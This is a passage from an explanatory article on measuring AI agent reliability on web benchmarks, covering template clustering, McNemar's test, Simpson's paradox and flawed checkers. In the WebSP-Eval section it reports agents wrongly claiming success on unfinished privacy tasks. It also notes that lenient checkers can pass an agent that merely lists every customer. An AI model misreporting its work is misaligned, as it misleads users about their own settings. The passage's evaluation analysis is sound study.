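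The reason is that an average of powers can be much higher than the power of an average. Suppose an agent has a 100% chance of passing each instance of one template and a 60% chance of passing each instance of another. Its average success rate is 80%, which raised to the tenth power gives 10.7%. But its chance of passing all ten instances of a template is 100% for the first and 0.6% for the second, which average to 50.3%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes a similar distinction for repeated attempts. The power formula applies to a single task, but an estimate for a population of tasks has to allow for differences between them.

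*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) works through one case between the two extremes, though it measures the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, rather than the chance that all of them do. If the chances of solving different problems are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the average chance that all k attempts fail is 1 ÷ (k + 1). By symmetry, the average chance that all k succeed is the same. With k = 10, it is 9.1%, compared with 0.1% if every problem had a 50% chance of being solved on each attempt, and 50% if the agent always solved half the problems and never solved the rest.

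The same comparison is possible for all eight web and terminal agents. The study also gives the share of templates on which an agent passed at least one of the ten instances, so the templates can be counted in three groups:

| Model | Interface | All ten passed, expected with equal chances | All ten passed | Some passed | None passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Web | 2.6 | 15 | 16 | 0 |
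| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal | 2.9 | 13 | 18 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Web | 1.3 | 5 | 27 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Terminal | 1.5 | 3 | 29 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Web | 0.9 | 5 | 24 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Terminal | 2.4 | 15 | 13 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Web | 0.3 | 4 | 29 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Terminal | 2.9 | 11 | 21 | 1 |

Every agent passed all ten instances of more templates than we would expect if it had the same chance of passing every task. The difference is smallest for the terminal agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which passed all ten on three templates, compared with an expected 1.5, and could easily be luck. But the same agent also failed all ten instances of one template, which would be extremely unlikely if it had a 73% chance of passing every task.

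The terminal agents with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differ by less than four points in average pass rate, but they would be useful in different ways. GPT-5.4 had no failures on 15 templates and no successes on five, so a company could start by automating the 15 and leave the five to people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had both successes and failures on 29 of the 33 templates, so the company could safely hand over few tasks without checking the results.

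If GPT-4 had the same 43% chance of solving every WorkBench task, we would expect fewer than one of the 69 templates to score 0% or 100%. In fact 15 did, which Styles and colleagues described as "just 15". The tasks within a template were far from identical, but they resembled each other much more than tasks picked at random from the benchmark.

WebArena's 2023 results show the same kind of clustering. If GPT-4 had a 14.41% chance of solving each instance, and every template had three or four instances, it would have solved at least one instance of about 98 templates. The histogram includes only 61 such templates.

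### Differences between instances, or chance?

Concentration explains why pass^10 can be much higher than the equal-chance prediction. It doesn't explain why an agent passes some instances of a template and fails others. Those differences might come from the details of each instance, randomness in the agent's behaviour, or both.

Here are three invented agents, each with an average pass rate of 80% on ten templates of ten instances:

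| How the agent behaves | Same-task pass^10 | Across-instance pass^10 |
|---|---|---|
| Has an 80% chance of passing on every run | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Always passes eight templates and always fails the other two | 80% | 80% |
| Always passes eight instances of each template and always fails the other two | 80% | 0% |

The agent in the last row has the lowest across-instance pass^10, even though it gets the same result every time it attempts a given task. Perhaps two of the ten instances in every template involve a long list, and the agent can't handle long lists. If so, fixing that weakness would raise its across-instance pass^10 from 0% to 100%.

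A real agent could be a mixture of all three, and one run per instance can't distinguish them. Bechard and colleagues repeated the whole ServiceNow test three times with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The overall success rate varied between repeats with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points, depending on the interface. If each task were passed independently, with a probability equal to the interface's average success rate, the standard deviation would be about 1.9 to 2.7 points. Three repeats are too few to be sure, but the results suggest that the agents tend to pass and fail the same tasks each time.

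### Can an agent build on its first success?

In the results above, agents began each task without any memory of earlier ones, so an agent that worked out how to order one iPad had to work it out again for the next order. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues suggested that agents with a memory could reuse strategies that had worked before.

Bechard and colleagues let the terminal agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, save notes in a folder and read them during later tasks. Most of the useful notes were about pitfalls, such as a field whose name in the API differs from its label on the screen. On ServiceNow, the folder grew quickly during the first third of the tasks and then levelled off, as the agent encountered fewer new kinds of task.

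With notes, the agent's success rate on ServiceNow rose from 73.6% to 77.0%, and its average cost per task fell from $0.78 to $0.44. The agent solved 11 more of the 330 tasks, but it went through them only once, in a fixed order, so some of that gain may be luck. The drop in cost is much clearer. Once the agent had worked out a procedure, it could look it up in its notes instead of exploring the software again.

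## Do agents with similar overall scores fail on the same kinds of task?

Agents with nearly equal scores often fail on different tasks. In the ServiceNow study described in the previous section, the web agent and the terminal agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 72.2% and 72.7% of all 729 tasks. Bechard and colleagues compared the two task by task on the 330 tasks in ServiceNow's own software. The terminal agent solved 55 tasks that the web agent failed, and the web agent solved 51 that the terminal agent failed. Always choosing the right agent for each task would solve 89.1% of the 330 tasks, more than 15 points above either agent alone.

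Each agent attempted each task only once, so some of these 106 differences are probably due to luck. One way to find the real ones is to look for kinds of task on which the same agent keeps winning, by more than luck would explain.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Bechard and colleagues check this with the exact version of McNemar's test. Quinn McNemar published the test in 1947, and according to *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), Thomas Dietterich adopted it in 1998 for comparing systems on benchmarks.

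The test uses only the tasks on which the two agents get different results. A task that both pass or both fail doesn't show which agent is better. If the agents are equally good, each of the remaining tasks is like a coin toss, because either agent is equally likely to be the one that passed. Suppose there are m such tasks, and the agent with more wins takes L of them. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if the agents are equally good:

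> p = 2 × [C(m, L) + C(m, L + 1) + … + C(m, m)] ÷ 2^m

If the result is above 1, p is 1. Researchers usually call a difference significant when p is below 0.05.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) includes an example comparing two methods on 20 tasks. Both methods solve seven tasks and both fail four. Of the other nine, the new method alone solves eight and the old method alone solves one. A paired test gives a p-value of 2 × (9 + 1) ÷ 512, or 0.039. Fisher's exact test, which ignores the pairing and compares 15 passes out of 20 with 8 out of 20, gives 0.054. Pairing helps here because it removes differences in task difficulty.

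The two Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents have different outcomes on almost a third of the ServiceNow tasks. One agent succeeds where the other fails on 55 tasks, and the reverse happens on 51. This split gives a p-value of about 0.77, so there is no sign that either agent is better overall.

### Where the web and terminal agents differ

Bechard and colleagues divided the 729 tasks into 18 categories and ran the test on each. The success rates below are averages over the study's four models.

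| Platform | Category | Tasks | Web | Terminal | p | Significant lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | Form creation | 50 | 67.0% | 89.0% | <0.001 | Terminal |
| ServiceNow | Dashboards | 40 | 36.2% | 39.1% | 0.302 | |
| ServiceNow | List filtering | 60 | 70.0% | 76.7% | 0.072 | |
| ServiceNow | List sorting | 60 | 62.5% | 75.4% | 0.003 | Terminal |
| ServiceNow | Knowledge base | 10 | 90.0% | 87.5% | 1.000 | |
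| ServiceNow | Navigation | 10 | 52.5% | 70.0% | 0.065 | |
| ServiceNow | Catalogue orders | 90 | 90.6% | 96.1% | 0.005 | Terminal |
| ServiceNow | Impersonation | 10 | 95.0% | 0.0% | <0.001 | Web |
| GitLab | Create | 49 | 85.6% | 82.0% | 0.388 | |
| GitLab | Read or list | 55 | 74.9% | 67.6% | 0.033 | Web |
| GitLab | Update | 28 | 89.3% | 85.7% | 0.424 | |
| GitLab | Social | 49 | 81.0% | 71.1% | <0.001 | Web |
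| GitLab | Miscellaneous | 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.000 | |
| GitLab | Composite | 9 | 47.2% | 47.2% | 1.000 | |
| ERPNext | Create | 126 | 63.5% | 64.1% | 0.727 | |
| ERPNext | Update | 34 | 92.6% | 86.8% | 0.134 | |
| ERPNext | Delete, cancel or disable | 22 | 92.0% | 96.6% | 0.289 | |
| ERPNext | Composite | 25 | 57.0% | 71.0% | 0.009 | Terminal |

The test separates the agents in seven categories, and Bechard and colleagues treat the other 11 as ties.

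The largest difference is in impersonation, which lets an administrator use ServiceNow as if logged in as someone else. The web agent does this in two clicks, by opening the user menu and picking the person. The terminal agent finds what looks like the right command and the server reports success, but nothing changes. Impersonation depends on cookies stored in the browser, which the terminal agent would have had to capture and send with its later requests. It didn't discover this with any of the four models.

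Form creation favours the terminal agent because the task is to create a record with the right value in every field. The terminal agent can write all the values into one request and send it again if the server rejects it. The web agent has to find and fill the fields on the page. It averaged 513,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) on these tasks, compared with 42,000 for the terminal agent. Bechard and colleagues give a similar explanation for the terminal agent's other three leads. Ordering from the catalogue requires choosing the right product options, sorting a list requires specifying the right query, and ERPNext's composite tasks require several records that refer to each other.

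In GitLab, the web agent can follow a user or star a project with one click, while the terminal agent first has to look up the user's or project's identifier. The web agent also does better on questions such as who made the most commits (saved changes to the code). GitLab displays the answer on a page, but the terminal agent has to work it out from the project's history.

The web agent scored slightly lower than the terminal agent on reading dashboard charts, 36.2% against 39.1%. By the same reasoning, it should have scored higher, because the terminal agent has to reconstruct the charts from the underlying data. These explanations fit the seven differences well, but they would not have predicted every result.

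Large differences on particular kinds of task can cancel out in the overall score. The terminal agent's 22-point lead on 50 form-creation tasks amounts to 11 tasks, and the web agent's 95-point lead on ten impersonation tasks amounts to 9.5. Together they change the gap between the agents' overall scores by about 0.2 percentage points.

### How reliable are the seven differences?

The main weakness of this analysis is that it pools the results of four models on the same tasks. The 50 form-creation tasks become 200 pairs of results, which the test wrongly treats as independent. If a confusing menu makes one task unusually hard in a browser, it may cause all four web agents to fail, and the test counts those failures as four separate pieces of evidence.

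The miscellaneous category has only two tasks, one about finding an access token and the other about a to-do list. With four models, these give eight pairs. If the terminal agent had won all eight, the p-value would have been 0.008, which would look like strong evidence even though it was based on only two tasks.

*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of five language models on 100 items about orthodontics, avoids this problem by using methods for matched or clustered data. An adjusted version of McNemar's test also exists. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, a medical study with several answers from each pair of people, gives the formula. For each cluster of related results, let d be one side's wins minus the other's, divided by the number of pairs in the cluster. The test statistic is then:

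> χ² = (sum of d over all clusters)² ÷ (sum of d² over all clusters)

A value above 3.84 means a p-value below 0.05. Clustering by task would account for different models attempting the same tasks. Clustering by template would also account for similarities between instances of the same template, and is much stricter. Form creation has five templates, so the statistic can't exceed 5 (p = 0.025), and it reaches 5 only if the terminal agent's lead is the same on all five. With so few clusters, the p-value is only a rough approximation.

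Impersonation, navigation and knowledge-base search have just one template each. With a single cluster, the formula gives a p-value of 1 whenever the agents differ at all, so no result could be significant. That is no reason to doubt the impersonation result. Across the four models, the web agent passed 38 of 40 attempts and the terminal agent passed none, so the p-value for these ten tasks is below 0.01 for each model on its own. But this test only shows that the web agent is better at impersonating users in ServiceNow. The claim that it is better at other operations that depend on a browser session rests on the explanation about cookies.

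Averaging over models can also hide differences between them. Three of the four models did better at sorting lists with the terminal agent, by 12 to 32 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 did better with the web agent, by 22 points. A company using Claude Opus 4.6 would draw the wrong conclusion from the average about which agent is better at sorting lists. In each of the other six categories with a significant difference, all four models did better with the same agent.

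Running 18 tests increases the risk of a false alarm. A simple correction is to divide 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.0028. Form creation, impersonation and GitLab's social tasks pass it easily, and list sorting is borderline. The web agent's lead on GitLab's read-or-list tasks is the weakest of the seven, with a p-value of 0.033.

The exact test is also cautious, so some of the "ties" may be real differences. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* reports that the test's false-alarm rate is barely above 3% even with 100 pairs, instead of the intended 5%. It finds that the mid-p test, a variant that counts only half the probability of the observed split, comes closer to 5%. On ServiceNow's navigation tasks, the published figures match a split of 9 to 2 in favour of the terminal agent. The p-value for this split is 0.065 with the exact test and 0.039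 with the mid-p test, so navigation is a tie only under the exact test. The terminal agent's lead of 17.5 points on these ten tasks is better described as uncertain than as a tie.

### An average can hide opposite effects

Another experiment in the study shows opposite effects cancelling out within a single agent. Bechard and colleagues gave the terminal agent a folder with each platform's official documentation and compared its results with and without it:

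| Platform | Sonnet 4.6, without | Sonnet 4.6, with | Opus 4.6, without | Opus 4.6, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow (330 tasks) | 73.6% | 67.3% | 79.1% | 81.2% |
| GitLab (192 tasks) | 76.5% | 79.1% | 80.2% | 78.7% |
| ERPNext (207 tasks) | 67.6% | 72.3% | 76.8% | 76.3% |
| All (729 tasks) | 72.7% | 71.8% | 78.7% | 79.2% |

With documentation, Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall score fell by only 0.9 points, but it solved about 21 fewer tasks on ServiceNow, about ten more on ERPNext and about five more on GitLab.

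Bechard and colleagues read the runs to find out why. ServiceNow's documentation is mostly for people who use its web pages, and its section for programmers lists every command without explaining which ones suit common jobs. The agent chose needlessly complicated methods and used much of its action limit on reading. Its average number of actions per task rose from 10.5 to 18.0. ERPNext's documentation is much closer to what the agent needed, with a page for each kind of record that gives its fields and explains how to create it.

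The pattern didn't repeat with Claude Opus 4.6, whose score rose slightly on ServiceNow and fell slightly on ERPNext. With one run per condition, the other agent's 4.7-point gain on ERPNext could easily be chance. Its 6.3-point drop on ServiceNow is more convincing, partly because the runs show how it happened. A paired test would be useful too, since the agent attempted the same tasks in both conditions.

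Broad task groups can also hide differences in what an agent fails at. In *EmailBench* (2026), a test of agents on office email, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 8 of 9 tasks involving folders but only 2 of 12 that required changing a calendar. Both kinds of task change stored data, so a breakdown into "reading" and "writing" would have put them in the same group.

### Differences between websites

One agent's success rate can vary widely between sites. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, tested Operator, a web agent that OpenAI released in early 2025, on a revised version of WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses live websites. The revised version has 535 tasks, with 35 for each of 14 sites and 45 for search engines. Operator completed 68.6% of all tasks, but it completed all 35 on Apple's site and only about 12 of 35 (35%) on Booking.com, a difference far too large to be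 due to chance.

OpenAI had reported 87% for Operator on the original WebVoyager, after leaving out an unknown number of tasks. The lower score doesn't mean that Operator got worse. Akkil and colleagues replaced tasks that a model could answer from memory with harder ones, required the agent to use the named website, and allowed retries only when the fault lay outside the agent. Two people judged each run. (Emergence AI, the company where the authors work, also builds web agents.)

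In older results on the original WebVoyager, two agents had fairly similar overall scores but very different strengths. In a comparison of 2024 agents, Emergence AI's *Our Agent-E SOTA Results on the WebVoyager Benchmark* lists 52.6% for WILBUR, which read only the text of pages, and 57.1% for the WebVoyager agent, which also used images. WILBUR scored 0.0% on Google Flights, compared with 51.6% for the WebVoyager agent, but led 81.0% to 60.3% on the BBC's site.

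Some sites are hard for all of these agents. On Booking.com, these two agents scored 38.6% and 32.6%, and Emergence AI's own Agent-E scored 27.3%, despite leading overall with 73.1%. Operator scored a similar 35%, although on somewhat different tasks. A low score on one site may therefore reflect the site more than the agent, and results from several agents are needed to tell which.

### Equal totals on security and privacy tasks

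*WebSP-Eval* (Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), published in *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, provides the clearest recent case of two agents with equal scores. It tests web agents on tasks such as refusing cookies, hiding a profile and logging out old devices. The benchmark has 200 instances on 28 live websites, drawn from 138 distinct tasks. Of these tasks, 62 appear twice, once with the relevant settings initially on and once with them off.

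Live accounts keep their settings between runs, so the team built a browser extension that records the clicks needed to reach a starting state and replays them before each attempt. Eight models ran in the same agent software, with a limit of 20 actions (not counting scrolling and waiting) and ten minutes per run. Three other models judged each run by majority vote, and their verdict agreed with human judgement on 95.5% of the 200 runs checked.

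When the instructions didn't include directions to the right page, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each passed 122 of the 200 instances, or 61%. Gemini 3 Pro was the best of the eight, with 165. The results by task category are:

| Task category | Instances | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account security and access | 22 | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Advertising and personalisation | 19 | 13 | 14 | 19 |
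| Cookies and tracking | 24 | 14 | 19 | 16 |
| Data and asset management | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Notifications and communication | 51 | 26 | 31 | 41 |
| Profile visibility | 22 | 14 | 10 | 21 |
| Social safety and moderation | 31 | 20 | 16 | 25 |
| Interface preferences | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| User privacy and data rights | 20 | 13 | 9 | 15 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on cookies and notifications but worse on profiles, social safety and data rights. It also beat Gemini 3 Pro on cookies, although Gemini 3 Pro solved 43 more instances overall.

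The contrasts between websites are larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 7 of 9 instances on Quora and 11 of 14 on GitHub, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 1 on Quora and 5 on GitHub. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 5 of 6 on the football site Goal, where Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 1. Steam, a video game shop, was hard for all eight models, and the best passed 9 of 17. In one Steam run, Gemini 3 Pro changed the right settings but never scrolled down to the save button.

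McNemar's test needs each agent's result on every instance, so the site totals aren't enough. On GitHub, if Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed all five instances that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed, the split is 6 to 0 and the p-value is 0.03. If Gemini 2.5 Pro failed three of those five, the split is 9 to 3 and the p-value is 0.15.

Chance also has a large effect on which tasks a model fails. Ramesh and colleagues gave each model two more attempts at the instances it had failed and at a sample of those it had passed. The results imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each solved about half of their original failures on at least one retry. Some of the differences between models on individual sites would probably shrink or disappear if the whole test were run again.

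There is stronger evidence that the two agents fail in different ways. Each had 78 failures, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran out of time or actions in 49 of them, compared with only 4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers also inspected a sample of about 40 failures per model, and could give a failure more than one label. In this sample, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly concluded that it had succeeded in 33 failures, compared with 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often failed to reach the right page, in 23 failures compared with 11. Wrongly reporting success is worse for a user than running out of time, which leaves the job visibly unfinished, because the user may not know that their profile, for example, is still public.

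Ramesh and colleagues also grouped the instances by interface element, such as links, checkboxes and toggles (on/off switches). The two agents passed almost the same number of the 98 instances that involve a toggle, 56 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ramesh and colleagues then used a model to identify, from the judge's explanations, which failures each element had caused. By this count, toggles caused 45 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures and 20 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The figure of 45 must be slightly too high, because Gemini 2.5 Pro failed only 42 of the toggle instances. The comparison also favours Claude Sonnet 4.5, because it leaves out runs that hit a limit and because an agent that never reaches a toggle can't set it wrongly.

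One likely problem is that agents click toggles that are already in the right position. Ramesh and colleagues tested this on the 62 tasks that have two starting states, most of which involve switching something off. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 19 of them only when the settings started on and 8 only when they started off, the largest gap among the eight models (McNemar's test, p = 0.052). Three models, including Gemini 3 Pro, had small gaps in the other direction. The researchers saw examples of the problem, but these counts are weak evidence that it affects most models.

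### When the task mix reverses the ranking

In each within-study comparison above, the agents attempted the same tasks. When agents attempt different tasks, one can outscore another in every group of tasks and still have a lower overall score, which is called Simpson's paradox. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) illustrates it with a university department that admits a larger share of both science and humanities applicants than another department, but a smaller share overall.

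Here is an invented example with two web agents, each tested on 100 tasks:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up information | 18 of 20 (90%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| Filling in forms | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Overall | 58 of 100 (58%) | 76 of 100 (76%) |

Agent A is better at both kinds of task, but it trails by 18 points overall because most of its tasks were forms, the harder kind. If each kind of task counted for half of the score, agent A would lead 70% to 62.5%.

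This can't happen when both agents run the same complete set of tasks and the same weights apply to both. The difference between their overall scores is then a weighted average of the differences within the groups:

> A's score − B's score = sum over groups of [group's weight × (A's pass rate − B's pass rate)]

If agent A leads in every group, it must also lead overall, because each group's weighted score difference is positive, or zero if the group has no weight. This holds for both micro and macro averages, as long as both agents are scored with the same kind.

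The groups also mustn't overlap. Suppose a test has seven tasks. Three involve both a toggle and a dropdown menu, two involve only a toggle, and two involve only a dropdown. Agent A passes the three mixed tasks and agent B passes the other four. Agent A leads 3 to 2 on toggle tasks and again on dropdown tasks, but loses 4 to 3 overall. Breakdowns by interface element, like the one in *WebSP-Eval*, have overlapping groups.

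Published scores on the original WebVoyager show how easily task sets can come to differ. As Akkil and colleagues report, the makers of the agent Browser Use removed 55 of the 643 tasks as impossible and scored 89% on the rest, though many of the 55 were merely difficult. The makers of another agent, Skyvern 2.0, removed eight tasks and scored 85.8%. If each agent had failed all the tasks its makers removed, the scores on the full set would be 81.4% for Browser Use and 84.7% for Skyvern, and their order would be reversed. (Skyvern's makers also made some of the remaining tasks easier, so even these figures aren't fully comparable.)

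The best comparison uses only the tasks that both agents attempted in the same form. If there are too few of these, a tester can calculate each agent's pass rate for every group of tasks and weight the groups the same way for both agents. This corrects for one agent having more form-filling tasks than the other, but not for its forms being longer or harder.

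## What can a very low or very high pass rate on one template mean?

An agent that fails every instance of a template may lack a skill the template needs, or the checker may be rejecting correct work. An agent that passes every instance may be good at that kind of task, it may have practised the template beforehand, or the checker may be too lenient. You can't tell which explanation is right from the pass rate alone, but you often can by examining the runs.

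### The agent may lack one skill

A template names a user's goal, and reaching the goal usually takes several skills. To count successful orders by month, as in template 270, an agent has to find the orders, restrict them to the right dates, leave out the unsuccessful ones, count the rest and report the result in the required format. An agent scores 0% whether it can't set the dates or gets only the format wrong.

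*WebSuite* (Li and Waldo, 2024) tested two early agents on a small online shop that recorded each action and divided every task into checkpoints, such as finishing a search or filling in a delivery address. Each agent ran eight times on each of two tasks. One agent, natbot, added a customised laptop to the basket in all eight runs of the first task, but completed an order in only one of eight runs of the second. In the other seven, it added the laptop to the basket and then failed at the delivery form, so that form accounts for the whole difference between the 100% and 12.5% pass rates.

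The other agent, SeeAct, failed all 16 runs. It reached the search results in 13 of them but never clicked the right link, although it did well in separate tests where clicking a link was the whole task. An agent can therefore have a skill and still fail to use it as one step of a longer task.

WebStep, the benchmark in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, tracks progress in much more detail, across 1,800 tasks on ten purpose-built websites. Each site runs on a formal model that defines its possible states and the actions that lead from one to another. When the agent clicks or types, the model computes the new state and the site redraws the page from it. A state includes the current page, any search terms and filters, and the details the agent has seen about each item. The log therefore records meaningful steps, such as opening a particular project, as well as clicks.

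In one example, the user asks the agent to find a software project called ultra-proxy, star it and create an issue (a report of something to fix). The agent opens the wrong project, goes back, finds the right one, stars it and types the issue's title, but never submits the form. An ordinary checker would record only a failure, but WebStep's log shows that the agent completed everything except the last step.

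With such logs, the WebStep team can separate finding the right item from finishing the task. These are the June 2026 results for three small agents:

| Agent | Completed the task | Found the right item | Completed the task after finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% |
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% |

The three models are within three points of each other overall, but UI-TARS is the best at finding the item and GUI-Owl is the best at finishing the task. All three fail most of their tasks before finding the right item, so better searching would help them more than better form-filling.

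The team also groups actions into five skills: searching, filtering, navigating between pages, inspecting an item's page, and committing, which means taking the final action that completes the task. For each task, the team finds a shortest correct route, notes which skills it uses, and checks whether the agent used each of those skills at least once.

The April 2026 version of *Where Did It Go Wrong?* compares OpenAI's agent, running GPT-5.4, with Qwen3.5-122B on a housing site. OpenAI's agent led by 23.7 percentage points on committing actions, such as sending a rental request, but trailed by 15.6 points on filtering. The June version adds an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a question-and-answer site, that agent led OpenAI's by 30.0 points on navigating but trailed it by 6.7 points on inspecting. A single pass rate for either site would average these differences together.

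These figures measure whether an agent used a skill, not how well. Part of OpenAI's lead on committing may come from earlier steps, because an agent that never finds a suitable home may never send a request. The filtering gap is also hard to interpret, because an agent can often reach the same home by opening listings one at a time, even if the shortest route uses a filter. OpenAI's agent may sometimes have managed without the filters, since it completed 82.2% of all tasks in the April results, compared with 57.9% for Qwen3.5. To show that filtering was the problem, the team would need to find failed runs in which a filter would have led the agent to the right home.

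In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring success at each skill. Their benchmark, MiniWeb, has 369 tasks on 65 artificial websites. They built the tasks from 37 basic interactions, such as editing a spreadsheet cell or setting a slider, and each interaction in a task is judged separately. They tested ten open-weight agents with models of 4 to 9 billion parameters.

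Dragging and drawing was the weakest skill group for all ten agents. On average, they succeeded in 12.4% of these interactions, compared with 38.0% for the next-weakest group, input and output outside the page. MiniWeb has only 17 tasks with dragging or drawing (11 sliders and 6 signatures), but the same result for ten agents is unlikely to be due to chance. In 72% of the failures, the agent reached the right slider or drawing area but went wrong during the gesture or just after it.

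This weakness could make an agent fail every instance of a template that needs a slider, but it would barely affect the overall score on most benchmarks, where such templates are rare. Pham-Dinh and colleagues used a model to label the interactions in 15,700 tasks from four older benchmarks, including WebArena, and only 0.3% of the labels involved dragging.

A long template can also have a pass rate near zero because the agent is slightly unreliable at everything, rather than weak at one skill. The ten agents completed 62% of the tasks that had a single interaction. For tasks with n interactions, their average success rate was within 3.8 percentage points of 0.62 to the power n. By this formula, they would complete about 24% of tasks with three interactions and 9% of tasks with five.

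Pham-Dinh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 3,128 short examples of individual interactions. On websites it had never seen, its success rate rose from 55.3% to 80.3% on single interactions, but only from 38.7% to 39.2% on full tasks. The trained model often stopped before it reached the interactions it had practised. Success on full tasks reached 58.1% when the team added a copy of the model without this training to plan the task and hand over one step at a time, so part of the problem was knowing what to do next.

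### The task or its checker may be wrong

How many instances a fault affects depends on where it is. A wrong reference answer affects only one instance. For example, *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on a computer-use agent, corrects the reference answer for WebArena's task 50 from 24 orders to 21. But instances of one template share most of their wording and often use the same kind of checker. If the shared wording doesn't specify the answer's format, an agent can do the work correctly every time and still fail every instance.

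Such faults have been common in WebArena. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reports that WebArena's vague instructions often lead agents to give reasonable answers that the checker marks as failures. The Surfer 2 team corrected 71 of the 812 tasks. For WebArena-Lite, a smaller edition, the *VisualAgentBench* (2024) team chose 165 tasks with different templates and corrected 39 of them.

The most thorough repair is *WebArena Verified*, which audited all 812 tasks. For the one baseline agent it evaluated, the new version reduced false negatives (successful runs that the checker scores as failures) by about 11%. Read literally, the figure means that for every 100 successful runs the old checkers failed, the new ones would fail about 89. It doesn't mean that 11% of the tasks were faulty or that agents' scores rise by 11 points. The reduction could be larger or smaller for another agent, especially one that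 words its answers differently.

In *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) compared experts' verdicts on web-agent runs with those of rule-based checkers, which are programs that apply fixed tests. The experts agreed with 83.8% of the successes the checkers reported, but the checkers recognised only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. The checkers therefore reported about two successes for every three the experts found.

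Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They found that 23 of these verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had succeeded, and in seven the task was impossible or something outside the agent blocked it. The results varied a lot between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Failed runs reviewed | Agent had succeeded | Task was broken |
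|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

In one of the WebArena cases, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the checker marked the run as a failure. AssistantBench uses the live web, where search engines sometimes broke down or asked the agent to prove it was human. WorkArena's checkers look up records in ServiceNow's software, and the reviewers found no wrong verdicts there. Each web benchmark had only about 23 runs, so the percentages are uncertain. The web runs come from the collection that Lù and colleagues published, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

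A more recent audit covers the original WebArena checker and a newer model. In October 2026, *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* reported a human review of GPT-5.5's failures across all 165 tasks in four settings (two action limits, each with and without written guides to the tasks). Reviewers changed a failure to a success only if the site, the screenshots or the agent's answer showed that the agent had met every requirement.

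| Setting | Successes by the checker | Successes after review | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 actions, no guides | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) | 9 |
| 15 actions, guides | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) | 12 |
| 25 actions, no guides | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) | 14 |
| 25 actions, guides | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) | 12 |

The review recovered 47 successes, which raised the pass rate by between 5.45 and 8.49 percentage points, depending on the setting. The checker had missed between 15.5% and 24.6% of the successes counted after the review. The checker credited GPT-5.5 without guides with six fewer solved tasks under the longer action limit than under the shorter one, but after the review the difference was one task.

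This audit can't show how often a fault repeats across a template, because WebArena-Lite has only one task from each. It also covers only failed runs, so it could raise scores but never lower them. Dong and colleagues reviewed only failures too, so both reviews would have missed a checker that marks incorrect work as correct.

Lenient checkers can make a pass rate too high. ServiceNow points out that the original WebArena could pass an agent on a request for data just because it had opened the right page. If all of a template's instances have this kind of checker, an agent could score 100% on the template without answering any of the questions.

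Text matching has a similar weakness. *Surfer 2* reports that 45 WebArena tasks require an exact match, while 176 only require the answer to contain certain words. On one of those 176, an agent asked for one customer's name could pass by listing every customer.

Outside web benchmarks, lenient faults may be more common than strict ones. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit that included Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer work. Of the 158 findings that survived checking, 91 were faults that made a checker too lenient and 29 were faults that made one too strict. One checker compared five totals from a set of transactions but not the customers they belonged to, so it gave full marks when every transaction belonged to an "unknown customer". These benchmarks are very different from WebArena, so the ratio may not hold there.

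### The agent may have met the template before

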